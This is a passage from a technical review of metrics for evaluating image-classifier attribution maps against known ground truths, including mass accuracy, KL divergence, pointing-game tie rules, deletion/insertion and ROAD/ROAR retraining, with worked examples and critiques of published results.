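$$\mathrm{mass\ accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i\in G} e_i}{\sum_i e_i}$$

Map A scores higher here, 0.70 to 0.52. The Focus score measures mass accuracy on mosaics, and the "energy pointing game" in *How to Probe* (2025) measures it on objects in photographs. Mass accuracy does not depend on how a map distributes attribution within the element, so it can't show that map A leaves out three of the four pixels.

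### Correlation and distributions

The remaining formulas need a number $g_i$ for every pixel of the correct answer. Statistical agreement measures compute a correlation, usually Pearson's:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2\,\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}}$$

Here $\bar e$ and $\bar g$ are the averages. Unlike most of the other measures, this one can use negative attributions as they are. But the correlation doesn't change if we add a constant to every pixel or multiply every pixel by the same positive number. Map B therefore correlates perfectly with the mask of the element, despite its uniform haze over the background. A rank correlation, like those in *FunnyBirds* and IDSDS, applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so it also ignores the sizes of the differences between values.

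Distribution-based measures treat the map and the correct answer as two ways of dividing a total of 1. Negative values have no place in such a division, so one has to set them to zero or drop their signs first. Similarity adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel:

$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_i \min(e_i, g_i)$$

If the correct answer is zero outside the element, similarity cannot exceed mass accuracy, and the gap between them comes from uneven attribution inside the element. Similarity does not depend on how far misplaced attribution is from the element. A map that puts all its attribution on pixel 5, next to the element, scores 0, and so does one that puts it all on pixel 10, which is farther away.

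The earth mover's distance does take distance into account. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance $d_{ij}$ from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f_{ij}\ge 0}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij}=e_i,\quad \sum_i f_{ij}=g_j$$

The amounts moved are $f_{ij}$. The measure penalizes a near miss only slightly, which is sensible for a blurred map but too lenient if the neighbouring pixels belong to a different object that the network doesn't use.

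Kullback–Leibler divergence sums $g_i\log(g_i/e_i)$ over the pixels. It becomes infinite if a map gives zero to a single pixel that the correct answer includes. To prevent this, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues insert a small number $\epsilon$ in their September 2026 framework:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i g_i\log\left(\frac{g_i}{e_i+\epsilon}+\epsilon\right)$$

Pixels outside the element have $g_i = 0$ and drop out of the sum, so it makes no difference where the misplaced attribution falls.

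The table shows how the two maps score against two possible correct answers. The even answer gives each pixel of the element 0.25. The uneven answer gives 0.70 to pixel 1 and 0.10 to each of pixels 2 to 4. Lower values are better in the last two rows.

| Measure | A, even answer | B, even answer | A, uneven answer | B, uneven answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
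| Rank accuracy | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Similarity | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Earth mover's distance | 1.30 | 2.40 | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| KL divergence, $\epsilon = 0.001$ | 3.88 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 1.09 |

Measures of the same kind can also rank the maps differently. Against the even answer, map B scores better on similarity, but map A scores better on earth mover's distance because its misplaced attribution lies close to the element. Against the uneven answer, which map scores better on KL divergence depends on $\epsilon$. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.01 changes the scores to 0.69 for map A and 1.03 for map B, so map A becomes the better one.

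Similarity and correlation reverse their ranking of the maps between the two answers. This matters more, because both answers have the same mask. Dividing a mask evenly to compute a similarity assumes that the network uses all four pixels equally. If the network relies mostly on pixel 1, the more faithful map gets the lower score. Mass accuracy doesn't need this assumption, so it is safer when only the location is known. However, it ignores how much the network uses each pixel, even when the designers know those amounts.

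Comparative measures, such as the three scores of BAM, leave open where attribution outside the tested region should fall.

### Bird silhouettes

The September 2026 framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues includes a real case in which measures conflict. They turned the images of *FunnyBirds* into silhouettes, with 1 for every pixel of the bird and 0 for the background. Some species differed only in colour, so the number of classes fell from 50 to 47. They trained only the last layers of a ResNet-50 network, which reached an F1 score of 0.89 on the silhouettes. To find the importance of a part of the bird, they set its pixels to 0, measured the drop in the network's output, and assigned that drop to every pixel of the part.

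Setting a part's pixels to 0 removes it less cleanly than redrawing a coloured bird without it. An eye in front of the head is invisible in a silhouette, but setting its pixels to 0 leaves a hole in the head. The network may respond erratically to such holes unless the training images contained similar ones.

They also used an area under the curve (AUC), besides similarity and KL divergence. This is usually the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen comparison pixel, with ties counting as half. Random maps score 0.5. The measure depends only on the order of the pixels. In the ten-pixel picture, if the comparison pixels are those outside the element, map B scores 1 and map A scores 0.44, which is worse than chance, because three of the element's pixels are at zero in map A. The framework's version draws comparison pixels from random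 locations, which can include the bird, so even a perfect map may not quite reach 1. The printed formula multiplies two rates that should form the axes of a curve, and it would give a high score to a map that marks everything. The reported scores fit the usual definition better.

These are the averages and standard deviations for the six methods:

| Method | Similarity | Area under the curve | KL divergence (lower is better) |
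|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 ± 0.430 | 0.510 ± 0.098 | 1.905 ± 1.519 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 ± 0.429 | 0.555 ± 0.123 | 1.895 ± 1.510 |
| Gradient | 0.378 ± 0.427 | 0.500 ± 0.026 | 1.903 ± 1.517 |
| RISE | 0.343 ± 0.382 | 0.573 ± 0.273 | 1.915 ± 1.505 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 ± 1.210 | 0.848 ± 0.165 | 1.551 ± 1.210 |
| LIME | 0.293 ± 0.164 | 0.932 ± 0.083 | 1.217 ± 0.664 |

Integrated Gradients ties for first on similarity, and LIME is last. On the other two measures, LIME is first and Integrated Gradients is near the bottom.

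The standard deviations make the similarity column hard to interpret. Integrated Gradients has an average of 0.380 and a standard deviation of 0.430. For scores between 0 and 1 with that average, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.485, which occurs only if every bird scores exactly 0 or 1. Integrated Gradients must therefore have scored close to 0 on many birds and close to 1 on many others. Its lead of 0.087 over LIME is probably too large to be chance with 470 birds, but neither average describes a typical bird. Three methods also have nearly identical averages and standard deviations, which suggests that their scores depend more on the bird than on the method. KernelSHAP's standard deviation of 1.210 is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. It is identical to the one in the KL column, so it's probably a copying error.

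LIME's high AUC is little evidence about the network, because LIME and KernelSHAP worked on superpixels from a segmentation program, which can easily separate a white bird from a black background. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain the high AUC this way, and add that the low similarity shows that both methods fail to divide the importance correctly among the parts.

They explain the low AUC of the gradient-based methods by a preference for the centre of the image, which lowers this AUC. This explanation doesn't fit Integrated Gradients well. Its baseline was 0, the same value as the background, so every background pixel had an attribution of exactly 0 if the network received the pixels on this scale. Negative attributions are a more likely cause. If half of the bird's pixels have positive attributions and half have negative ones, half rank above the background and half below, and the AUC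 is about 0.5. Recomputing the AUC from absolute values would test this.

DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP also used 0 to represent an absent pixel. This is the right value here because the benchmark removes parts in the same way, but it also makes the methods' baseline match the background, which it would not do on a photograph.

The same framework includes a test on tables of numbers, where the plain gradient scored a near-perfect similarity of 0.980, against 0.642 for Integrated Gradients and 0.560 for LIME. The definition of the correct answer nearly guarantees the gradient's high score. Each input had 100 steps, and its importance was the change in output when the input went down by one step. For such a small step, the change is almost exactly proportional to the gradient.

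### Negative attribution in mosaics

Mass accuracy, as most mosaic benchmarks compute it, sets negative attributions to zero. Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, brought them back by borrowing the table that people use to count a classifier's right and wrong answers. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended the list of measures. They add up the attribution in a mosaic in four groups, using the size of the negative values:

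| | Photographs of the target class | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive attribution | true positive ($tp$) | false positive ($fp$) |
| Negative attribution | false negative ($fn$) | true negative ($tn$) |

The main measures are:

$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{tp}{tp+fp}, \qquad \mathrm{sensitivity}=\frac{tp}{tp+fn}, \qquad \mathrm{specificity}=\frac{tn}{tn+fp}$$

$$\mathrm{accuracy}=\frac{tp+tn}{tp+tn+fp+fn}, \qquad \mathrm{F1}=\frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn}$$

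Precision is the Focus score. Sensitivity is another name for recall, but here it is a share of the attribution on the target photographs rather than of the element's pixels.

A method that never produces negative values has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 on any mosaic where it marks both kinds of photograph, whatever the network does. Fresz and colleagues therefore report only precision for such methods, which include LIME and Grad-CAM. But a method that produces only a few negative values also has an inflated sensitivity. For example, on a mosaic in which half the photographs belong to the target class, a map that gives every pixel the same positive value is as useless as one that gives pixels random signs. Both have a precision of 0.5, but the first has an F1 score of 0.67 and the second 0.5. The paper's rule that 0.5 corresponds to random guessing therefore doesn't hold for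 every measure on the list.

The scheme also assumes that photographs of other classes contain evidence against the target class. A photograph of a sports car may have no effect on the score for "tabby cat". Negative attribution on the car would then be wrong, but the scheme would count it as a true negative. A photograph of a cat on a car seat may also contain evidence against "cat", and the scheme would count negative attribution to that evidence as a false negative even though it is correct.

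Fresz and colleagues tested eight methods on two networks, ResNet50 and VGG11. One set of mosaics combined tabby cats with sports cars, another combined two similar breeds of mountain dog, and the third consisted of the 10,000 ImageNet mosaics from the original Focus experiment. No method did well on every measure. B-cos, a type of network designed to supply its own attribution maps, had high precision but a specificity close to 0 because it produced almost no negative values. Fresz and colleagues count this as a failure, but it could be correct if such a network relies mostly on evidence for a class rather than against it. In 2024, LIME had the best average precision on ImageNet with ResNet50 but only the fifth best with VGG11. The highest average specificity with ResNet50 was below 0.6.

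### Reliability tests from psychometrics

The correct answer in a mosaic is an approximation, so Fresz and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They adapted two tests that Tomsett and colleagues had taken from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it should. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

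Inter-rater reliability normally measures how far several psychologists agree when they rate the same patients. Here, each mosaic takes the place of a psychologist, and it "rates" the attribution methods by ranking them on one measure. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ between these rankings with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

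It is 1 if every mosaic ranks the methods in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are random. The table shows the values for ResNet50 and the four methods with negative attributions (B-cos, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP).

| Measure | Cats and cars | Mountain dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
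| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Fresz and colleagues conclude that the added measures are generally more reliable than precision. Specificity on ImageNet is an exception, at 0.49 compared with 0.61 for precision, although it was more reliable than precision with VGG11.

The mountain dog mosaics show why high reliability can mislead. The two breeds look so similar that even a faithful map would have trouble separating their photographs, so the precision rankings are close to random. Yet sensitivity and specificity rank the methods almost identically on every mosaic, probably because both depend heavily on how much negative attribution a method produces, which is a stable property of the method. Fresz and colleagues found that the excess of positive values was especially large on these mosaics. An alpha of 0.98 would then mean that the measure consistently detects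 this property, which is not what the evaluation is meant to test.

Inter-method reliability is the degree to which different methods score high or low on the same mosaics. If some mosaics are hard to explain, all methods should score low on them. For each pair of methods, Fresz and colleagues computed the rank correlation between their precision scores over all mosaics. For cats and cars, the highest correlation was 0.54, most were close to 0, and some were negative. On the mountain dogs, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had a correlation close to 1, but these methods are closely related. When one method scores low on a mosaic, the others therefore usually don't. This makes low Focus scores less useful for finding biases in a network, because another attribution method would often score low on different mosaics.

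Neither test catches a map that marks a single correct pixel, which, as Fresz and colleagues acknowledge, still gets a perfect precision.

### Ties, empty maps and resolution

Scoring the pointing game requires a choice about ties, because several pixels can share the highest value. LIME and KernelSHAP produce ties by giving one value to a whole superpixel. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which introduces a family of backpropagation methods, measured how such ties affect the score. It used the pointing game from Quantus, a widely used software package. This version counts a hit if any of the highest-valued pixels lies inside the object, so a superpixel that only touches the object's edge is enough.

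The paper compared this rule with two others on 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using a vision transformer. One picks a pixel at random from those with the highest value, and the other first averages every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels. LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

| Method | Typical number of highest pixels | Any highest pixel | One random highest pixel | After averaging over cells |
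|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |

When only one pixel counts, KernelSHAP falls from first to fifth among the sixteen maps in the full comparison, and LRP-γ moves into first. LIME drops from well above SmoothGrad to just below it. These changes show that a large part of the superpixel methods' lead came from the tie rule, although none of the results proves that a map is faithful. The new rule also helps the paper's own methods, which usually have a single highest pixel, but it is justified because under the original rule a map with the same value everywhere would be a hit on every image.

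Averaging over cells removes a different disadvantage, which affects detailed maps. One noisy pixel just outside the object can turn a hit into a miss in these maps, but coarse maps have no such isolated pixels. Averaging raised LRP-γ's score by almost 10 points. It suits comparisons of methods with different resolutions, although it discards the fine detail that some of them are designed to provide.

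Ties affect rank accuracy too. Suppose a map of the ten-pixel picture marks only pixel 1 and gives zero to the rest. The other three places in the top four must then be filled from nine tied pixels. Software that breaks ties from left to right picks pixels 2 to 4, for a perfect score of 1. Software that works from right to left gives 0.25, and random choice gives 0.5 on average. Maps from methods that set negative values to zero, such as Grad-CAM, can have many such ties. Using a fixed number of top pixels can also make a perfect score impossible. *Playing the Network Backward* uses the top 1,000, so even a perfect map of an object with 600 pixels can't score above 0.6.

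Some maps are empty, meaning that they have no positive attribution. Rao and colleagues note that their localization score is undefined for such maps because the formula divides by zero. *DAVE* leaves them out of the average, and Arras and colleagues did the same with Grad-CAM maps that were zero everywhere. If a method returns an empty map for one image in ten and averages 0.80 on the others, its score is 0.80 when empty maps are left out and 0.72 when they count as zero. In *Playing the Network Backward*, a tiny constant in the denominator gives an empty map a mass accuracy of 0, while the tie rule for the pointing game gives the same map a perfect score.

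Researchers also have to combine the three colour channels of each pixel into one number. If the attributions for red, green and blue are 3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0, but the sum of their absolute values is 6. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best one for each method and measure. They also tried squaring the gradient. Squaring keeps positive values in the same order, so rank accuracy doesn't change, but the largest values make up more of the total. In the ten-pixel example, it would raise the mass accuracy of map A from 0.70 to 0.94 and that of map B from 0.52 to 0.64. Choosing the best variant this way requires the correct answer, which users don't have, so the results show what a method can achieve rather than what users should expect.

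The name "grid pointing game" is ambiguous. Rao and colleagues use it for a mass accuracy. The main text of *DAVE* describes it as a test of whether the highest pixel lies in the correct region, but the appendix gives the formula for the share of positive attribution in that region. A map with its highest pixel in the correct cell but 70% of its positive attribution elsewhere would score 1 on the first version and 0.3 on the second. *DAVE* appears to have used the share, because it reports a score of 60.19% for one of its networks. Its test had 500 grids with four classes each, or 2,000 maps, so a count of hits would give a multiple of 0.05% unless some maps were left out.

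## Deletion and insertion scores checked against known answers

Most papers that introduce an attribution method still rank it by deletion and insertion on photographs. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares methods this way on ImageNet. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) drops Average Drop because of a known flaw and keeps deletion and insertion, though it calls such measures imperfect. Neither score needs a ground truth, but where one exists, researchers can also score the same maps against it and see whether the rankings agree.

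### A network that counts coloured pixels

For this purpose, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, designed a dataset and a network together. Each image has four patches, each with its own colour, on a dark grey background with the RGB value (20, 20, 20). The class is the colour with the most pixels. They set the network's weights by hand. To detect the colour $(R, G, B)$, a group of units computes

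$$C(r,g,b)=\max\big(0,\ I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if $r = R$ and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers add up the matches, so every pixel of a colour raises that colour's logit by exactly 1. The correct map is 1 on the winning colour, −1 on the other three and 0 on the background.

A trained network may respond erratically to unfamiliar images, so Zhang and colleagues built a similar reaction into their network. They added units that respond to any colour other than the five expected ones and feed into the counting layers through random connections. They then ran deletion and insertion with black, the usual fill-in value, which looks almost like the background but activates these units.

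The table ranks eight methods by four measures. The F1 score combines precision and recall on the pixels of the winning colour. Sensitivity-N blanks random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the pixels' total attribution. The IBA method masks values inside the network.

| Method | F1 | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| IBA | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
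| Guided Backprop | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Deep SHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the Spearman correlation with the F1 ranking is 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. But the correlations calculated from the ranks in the table are −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, so either the ranks or the reported correlations contain an error.

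Even the published correlations would be weak evidence. With eight methods, two unrelated rankings correlate at 0.65 or more, positively or negatively, nearly one time in ten. One method can also change the result considerably. Without Integrated Gradients, the deletion correlation calculated from the ranks rises from −0.19 to 0.04. The experiment therefore can't establish that Sensitivity-N is better than deletion, or that deletion is useless.

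A method can rank first on both insertion and deletion but seventh on F1. The value used to replace deleted pixels may explain this. If Integrated Gradients used a black baseline, as the main text states, both its map and the deletion score compare the image with a black one. Turning a background pixel black changes this network's output, so marking the background is correct for that comparison. The F1 score counts it as an error because the ground-truth map treats the grey background as the absence of evidence.

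The deletion score also leaves out much of what F1 measures. Suppose the winning colour has 300 pixels, the runner-up has 280, and the extra units are switched off. Because the logits are pixel counts, the winner's probability is still above 99% after 15 of its pixels are deleted, but below 1% after 25. Two maps that agree on those 25 pixels get almost the same deletion score, even if one is wrong about the rest of the image.

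Without the extra units, the reported correlations rise to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. This fits the explanation that unfamiliar colours distort the scores, but the second comparison also uses a different correct answer, which includes the pixels that count against the class. That change alone could explain why IBA falls from second place to last on F1, since IBA marks only positive evidence.

The correlations are 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00 when the network does a simpler task, counting white pixels on a black background. For this task, Zhang and colleagues adapted insertion and deletion to count the steps at which the output changed. That count equals the number of relevant pixels inserted or removed, so agreement with the ground truth is nearly guaranteed.

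### Trivial maps that score well

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the measures themselves in May 2026, starting with maps that contain no information about the network. One of these, HalfCAM, has the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, HalfCAM scored about as well as real methods on Average Drop and on ADCC, a measure designed to prevent such failures.

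ADCC is the harmonic mean of 1 minus Average Drop, 1 minus Complexity (the average value of the map), and Coherency (the correlation between the map and a new map computed on the image masked by the first). Masking an image with HalfCAM only halves its brightness, so the network usually still recognises it. With an Average Drop of 0.1, a Complexity of 0.5 and a Coherency of 1, HalfCAM's ADCC is 0.73.

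Their own measure, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with ROAD (Remove and Debias):

$$\mathrm{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\Big(f(x_{\text{low},k})-f(x_{\text{high},k})\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $f$ is the class probability, $x_{\text{low},k}$ is the image with the fraction $k$ of pixels with the lowest attribution removed, and $x_{\text{high},k}$ is the image with the same fraction removed from the highest. $K$ contains 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. ROAD fills each gap from the surrounding pixels and adds a little noise. Nearly all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied, so their order is arbitrary and ROAD is close to 0. If ROAD is 0.02, ARCC is only 0.06. The printed formula fails when a map ranks pixels backwards and ROAD is negative. With the same Complexity and Coherency, a ROAD of −0.4 would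 give an ARCC of 6, so negative values need separate treatment.

Domeniconi and colleagues then compared the measures with known answers. They applied ten attribution methods to four networks trained on geometric shapes in crowded picture-book scenes. The ground-truth score was the cosine similarity between a map and the mask of the shape. ARCC had the highest correlation with this score and Average Drop the lowest. On *FunnyBirds*, the benchmark of birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD correlated about equally well with the benchmark's overall score, and Average Drop was again last. (The text calls these Pearson correlations, while the caption of the chart says Spearman.)

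The result against Average Drop is convincing because that metric's weakness follows from its formula and appears on both datasets. ARCC's lead over ROAD is less convincing because it disappears on *FunnyBirds*. ARCC's Complexity term also favours small maps, and the dataset where ARCC leads was designed to include very small shapes.

ROAD's good result on *FunnyBirds* is also partly due to the similarity of the two methods. Much of the benchmark's score comes from removing bird parts and measuring the output, and ROAD does the same with pixels. Their agreement is evidence that ROAD's crude pixel removal gives results similar to clean removal, at least for drawn birds.

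The same paper uses ARCC to evaluate its own method, RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from several layers. RefineCAM raised the ARCC score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.47 to 0.65 on one network but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on another. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to lower the map's values, so some of the improvement may come from the Complexity term.

### From high accuracy to the correct map

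Domeniconi and colleagues infer from accuracies of about 99% that the networks' decision regions match the shapes. The scenes did not predict the class, so the networks must use the shapes, but they could use only part of a shape or use other parts of the image as well.

A classifier can distinguish a square from a circle by one corner, so a faithful map may mark only part of the shape. Cosine similarity, like an overlap score, penalises such a map. The pixels just outside the shape may also matter, because an edge is visible only by contrast with its surroundings. An empty circle differs from a filled one in the scenery inside it, which a mask of the outline leaves out.

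These errors in the mask affect the evaluation of the measures. If a network uses only corners, ROAD should favour maps that mark corners, while cosine similarity with the mask favours maps that fill the shape. The correlation between the two then falls, even though ROAD correctly reflects what the network uses. Rendering the same shape on many backgrounds, and with parts erased, would show how much each region matters to the network.

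Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of a network that is accurate without using the expected features. They trained it on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. It classified both images correctly, even when shown only the edge objects, but got only one right when shown only the central objects. We can infer little from this about a network trained on thousands of images, and both objects in the example predicted the class, so it doesn't show that the shape networks used the scenery.

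### Retraining and its own distortions

ROAR, which retrains the network after removing the top-ranked pixels, avoids testing a network on images unlike its training data. It has a different problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe with information theory. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, the information about the class that remains is

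$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second if the fill hides which pixels are missing, and is 0 if the mask is plainly visible.

Suppose the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the pixels that a correct map highlights leaves a hole where the object was. The new network can infer the class from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score.

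Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD, fills in the removed pixels in a way that makes the removal harder to detect. They found that this let them skip the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Rankings of attribution methods also became more consistent between removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest first. However, consistent rankings can still be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that blurring an attribution map, or spreading its local maxima, improved its ROAD result in most comparisons, although neither operation adds information about the network.

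*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) describes another fault in ROAR, called the Sign issue. ROAR removes the highest values first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image. These pixels can lie on the object. Suppose a husky's fur adds 1 to the logit for "husky" and 3 to the logit for "wolf", and the rest of the picture contributes 4 and 2. The fur makes both logits 5, so the probability of "husky" falls from 88% to 50%. A correct map for that probability gives the fur a negative value. ROAR therefore leaves the fur in place, and the new network learns to recognise huskies by it.

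Their remedy is to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the rest and see how accurate a retrained network can be. A cheaper version, KAFT-C, retrains only the final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. A companion test, |RAFT-C|, removes pixels in order of the size of their attribution, ignoring the sign. The area between the two accuracy curves is the score. These are some of the results on ImageNet, where higher is better:

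| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 30.07 | 30.05 |

The Sign issue is real, but the evidence for the new tests meant to fix it is partly circular. In experiments on three small datasets, Cai and colleagues expected, for theoretical reasons, that Integrated Gradients would win, and they took its win as support for the tests. When it failed on the transformer, they looked for the cause in Integrated Gradients. Either conclusion could be right, but neither experiment had a known answer to check it against. Integrated Gradients also used the same baseline that the test used for missing pixels.

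Masks can also be informative when the top pixels are kept. A map that traces the outline of a kite leaves a kite-shaped set of pixels, which a network can learn to recognise. An edge filter would therefore be a harder control than the random map used.

### Changing the fill-in value

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how deletion scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels, using breast scans and a vision transformer with a modest accuracy of 57%. The "black" and "white" replacements were values outside the range of the scans. Attention masking instead leaves out a patch by blocking it inside the transformer. Lower deletion scores are better.

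| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the two best methods swap places, but their scores never differ by more than 0.010, which is within the uncertainty. The distance from a random order is more informative. It is 0.009 with black and 0.176 with attention masking, so a researcher who used only black might conclude that the maps were almost worthless.

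In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues replaced deleted pixels in ordinary photographs with black, white or one of two kinds of random fill, and compared the resulting rankings of nine methods and three dummy maps. With single-pixel deletion, the rankings under two fills sometimes had a Kendall rank correlation below 0.2. When whole patches were deleted, the correlation stayed above 0.85. Yet both versions ranked a map of random values well on ResNet-50, so stable rankings can still be wrong.

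Other results are more favourable to the scores. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, found that three methods ranked in the same order whether the fill was noise, black or blur, although the scores changed. The top method, Ra-NEM, was their own, and they had trained it to maximise these scores with all three fills. Its lead was large, so this is weak evidence about methods with closer scores. *MambaLIFT* (2026) reports that its new method beat a rival on both versions of a network with a mean-colour fill, but not consistently with a blur.

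The background can change the scores too. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, 2024) trained decision trees to predict a number calculated from the shapes in each image. A decision tree tests one pixel after another, and the researchers treated the tested pixels as a perfect explanation. One measure, the correlation between removed attribution and the change in output, averaged 0.79 on black backgrounds and 0.30 on textured ones. A region-based deletion measure scored about 0.2 on both.

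Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the measures are unreliable because they expect a perfect explanation to score 1. That standard is too strict, since even an ideal deletion order can lower the output only as far as the model allows, and replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, even if the tree tests that pixel. They also weighted the pixels by a training criterion that need not match each pixel's effect on the output for a single image. The large drop on textures is better evidence of a problem, though the two backgrounds required different trees.

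### What a known answer can certify

A single counterexample on a benchmark is enough to refute a general claim about a score. HalfCAM, for example, shows that a good ADCC doesn't guarantee an informative map. A high correlation with ground truth is harder to generalize, because it applies only to the networks, maps and fill-in values in the experiment. Domeniconi and colleagues, for example, took their class activation maps from an early layer, while most users take them from the last layer.

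The correlation also depends on which correct answer the benchmark uses. A mask marks where the evidence is, whereas deletion measures what happens when pixels change to a particular value. In photographs, that change usually produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. IDSDS reduces this problem by training the network on images with missing patches, but its answer then applies to the retrained network rather than the original.

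Researchers can still check the score on the photographs themselves by scoring a random map, an edge filter and HalfCAM alongside the real methods, and repeating the test with several fills. If one of these dummy maps wins, the score can't support a ranking on those images. If every dummy map loses under every fill, the score has passed a necessary test, but the order of the real methods may still be wrong.

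## How the properties depend on one another

An evaluation's images, positions, background, correct answer and measure can each change which attribution method ranks best. Designers seldom choose these separately. For example, using a mosaic of photographs also determines where the elements go and leaves no background.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured how closely the seven properties go together with Cramér's V, a number calculated from a table of counts. It is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if one of them determines the other:

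$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here $n$ is the number of benchmarks and $k$ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. $O$ is the count in a cell, and $E$ is the count one would expect if the properties were unrelated (the row total times the column total, divided by $n$). These are the counts for type of element and position, with the expected counts in brackets:

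| | Predefined | Random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 (2.25) | 5 (3.75) | 6 |
| Complex | 0 (1.875) | 5 (3.125) | 5 |
| Real | 5 (1.875) | 0 (3.125) | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The cell for real images in predefined positions contributes (5 − 1.875)²/1.875, or 5.2. The contributions of all six cells add up to 12.44. With $n = 16$ and $k = 2$, V is the square root of 12.44/16, which is 0.88.

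The first five values in the next table come from the review, and the sixth follows from the review's classification. Some of the classifications are doubtful, so the last two columns show how changing one of them affects V.

| Properties | V | Doubtful classification changed | New V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and background | 1.00 | Ross and colleagues' unused pixels count as a uniform background | 0.88 |
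| Type and reusability | 1.00 | Zhou and colleagues' benchmark counts as reusable | 0.89 |
| Ground-truth value and measure | 0.91 | *FunnyBirds* counts by its rank correlation | 0.87 |
| Type and position | 0.88 | Zhou and colleagues' regions count as predefined | 0.76 |
| Reusability and background | 0.87 | Ross and colleagues' unused pixels count as a uniform background | 1.00 |
| Ground-truth definition and value | 0.69 | Yang and Kim's and Shah and colleagues' definitions swap, as in the review's text | 0.82 |

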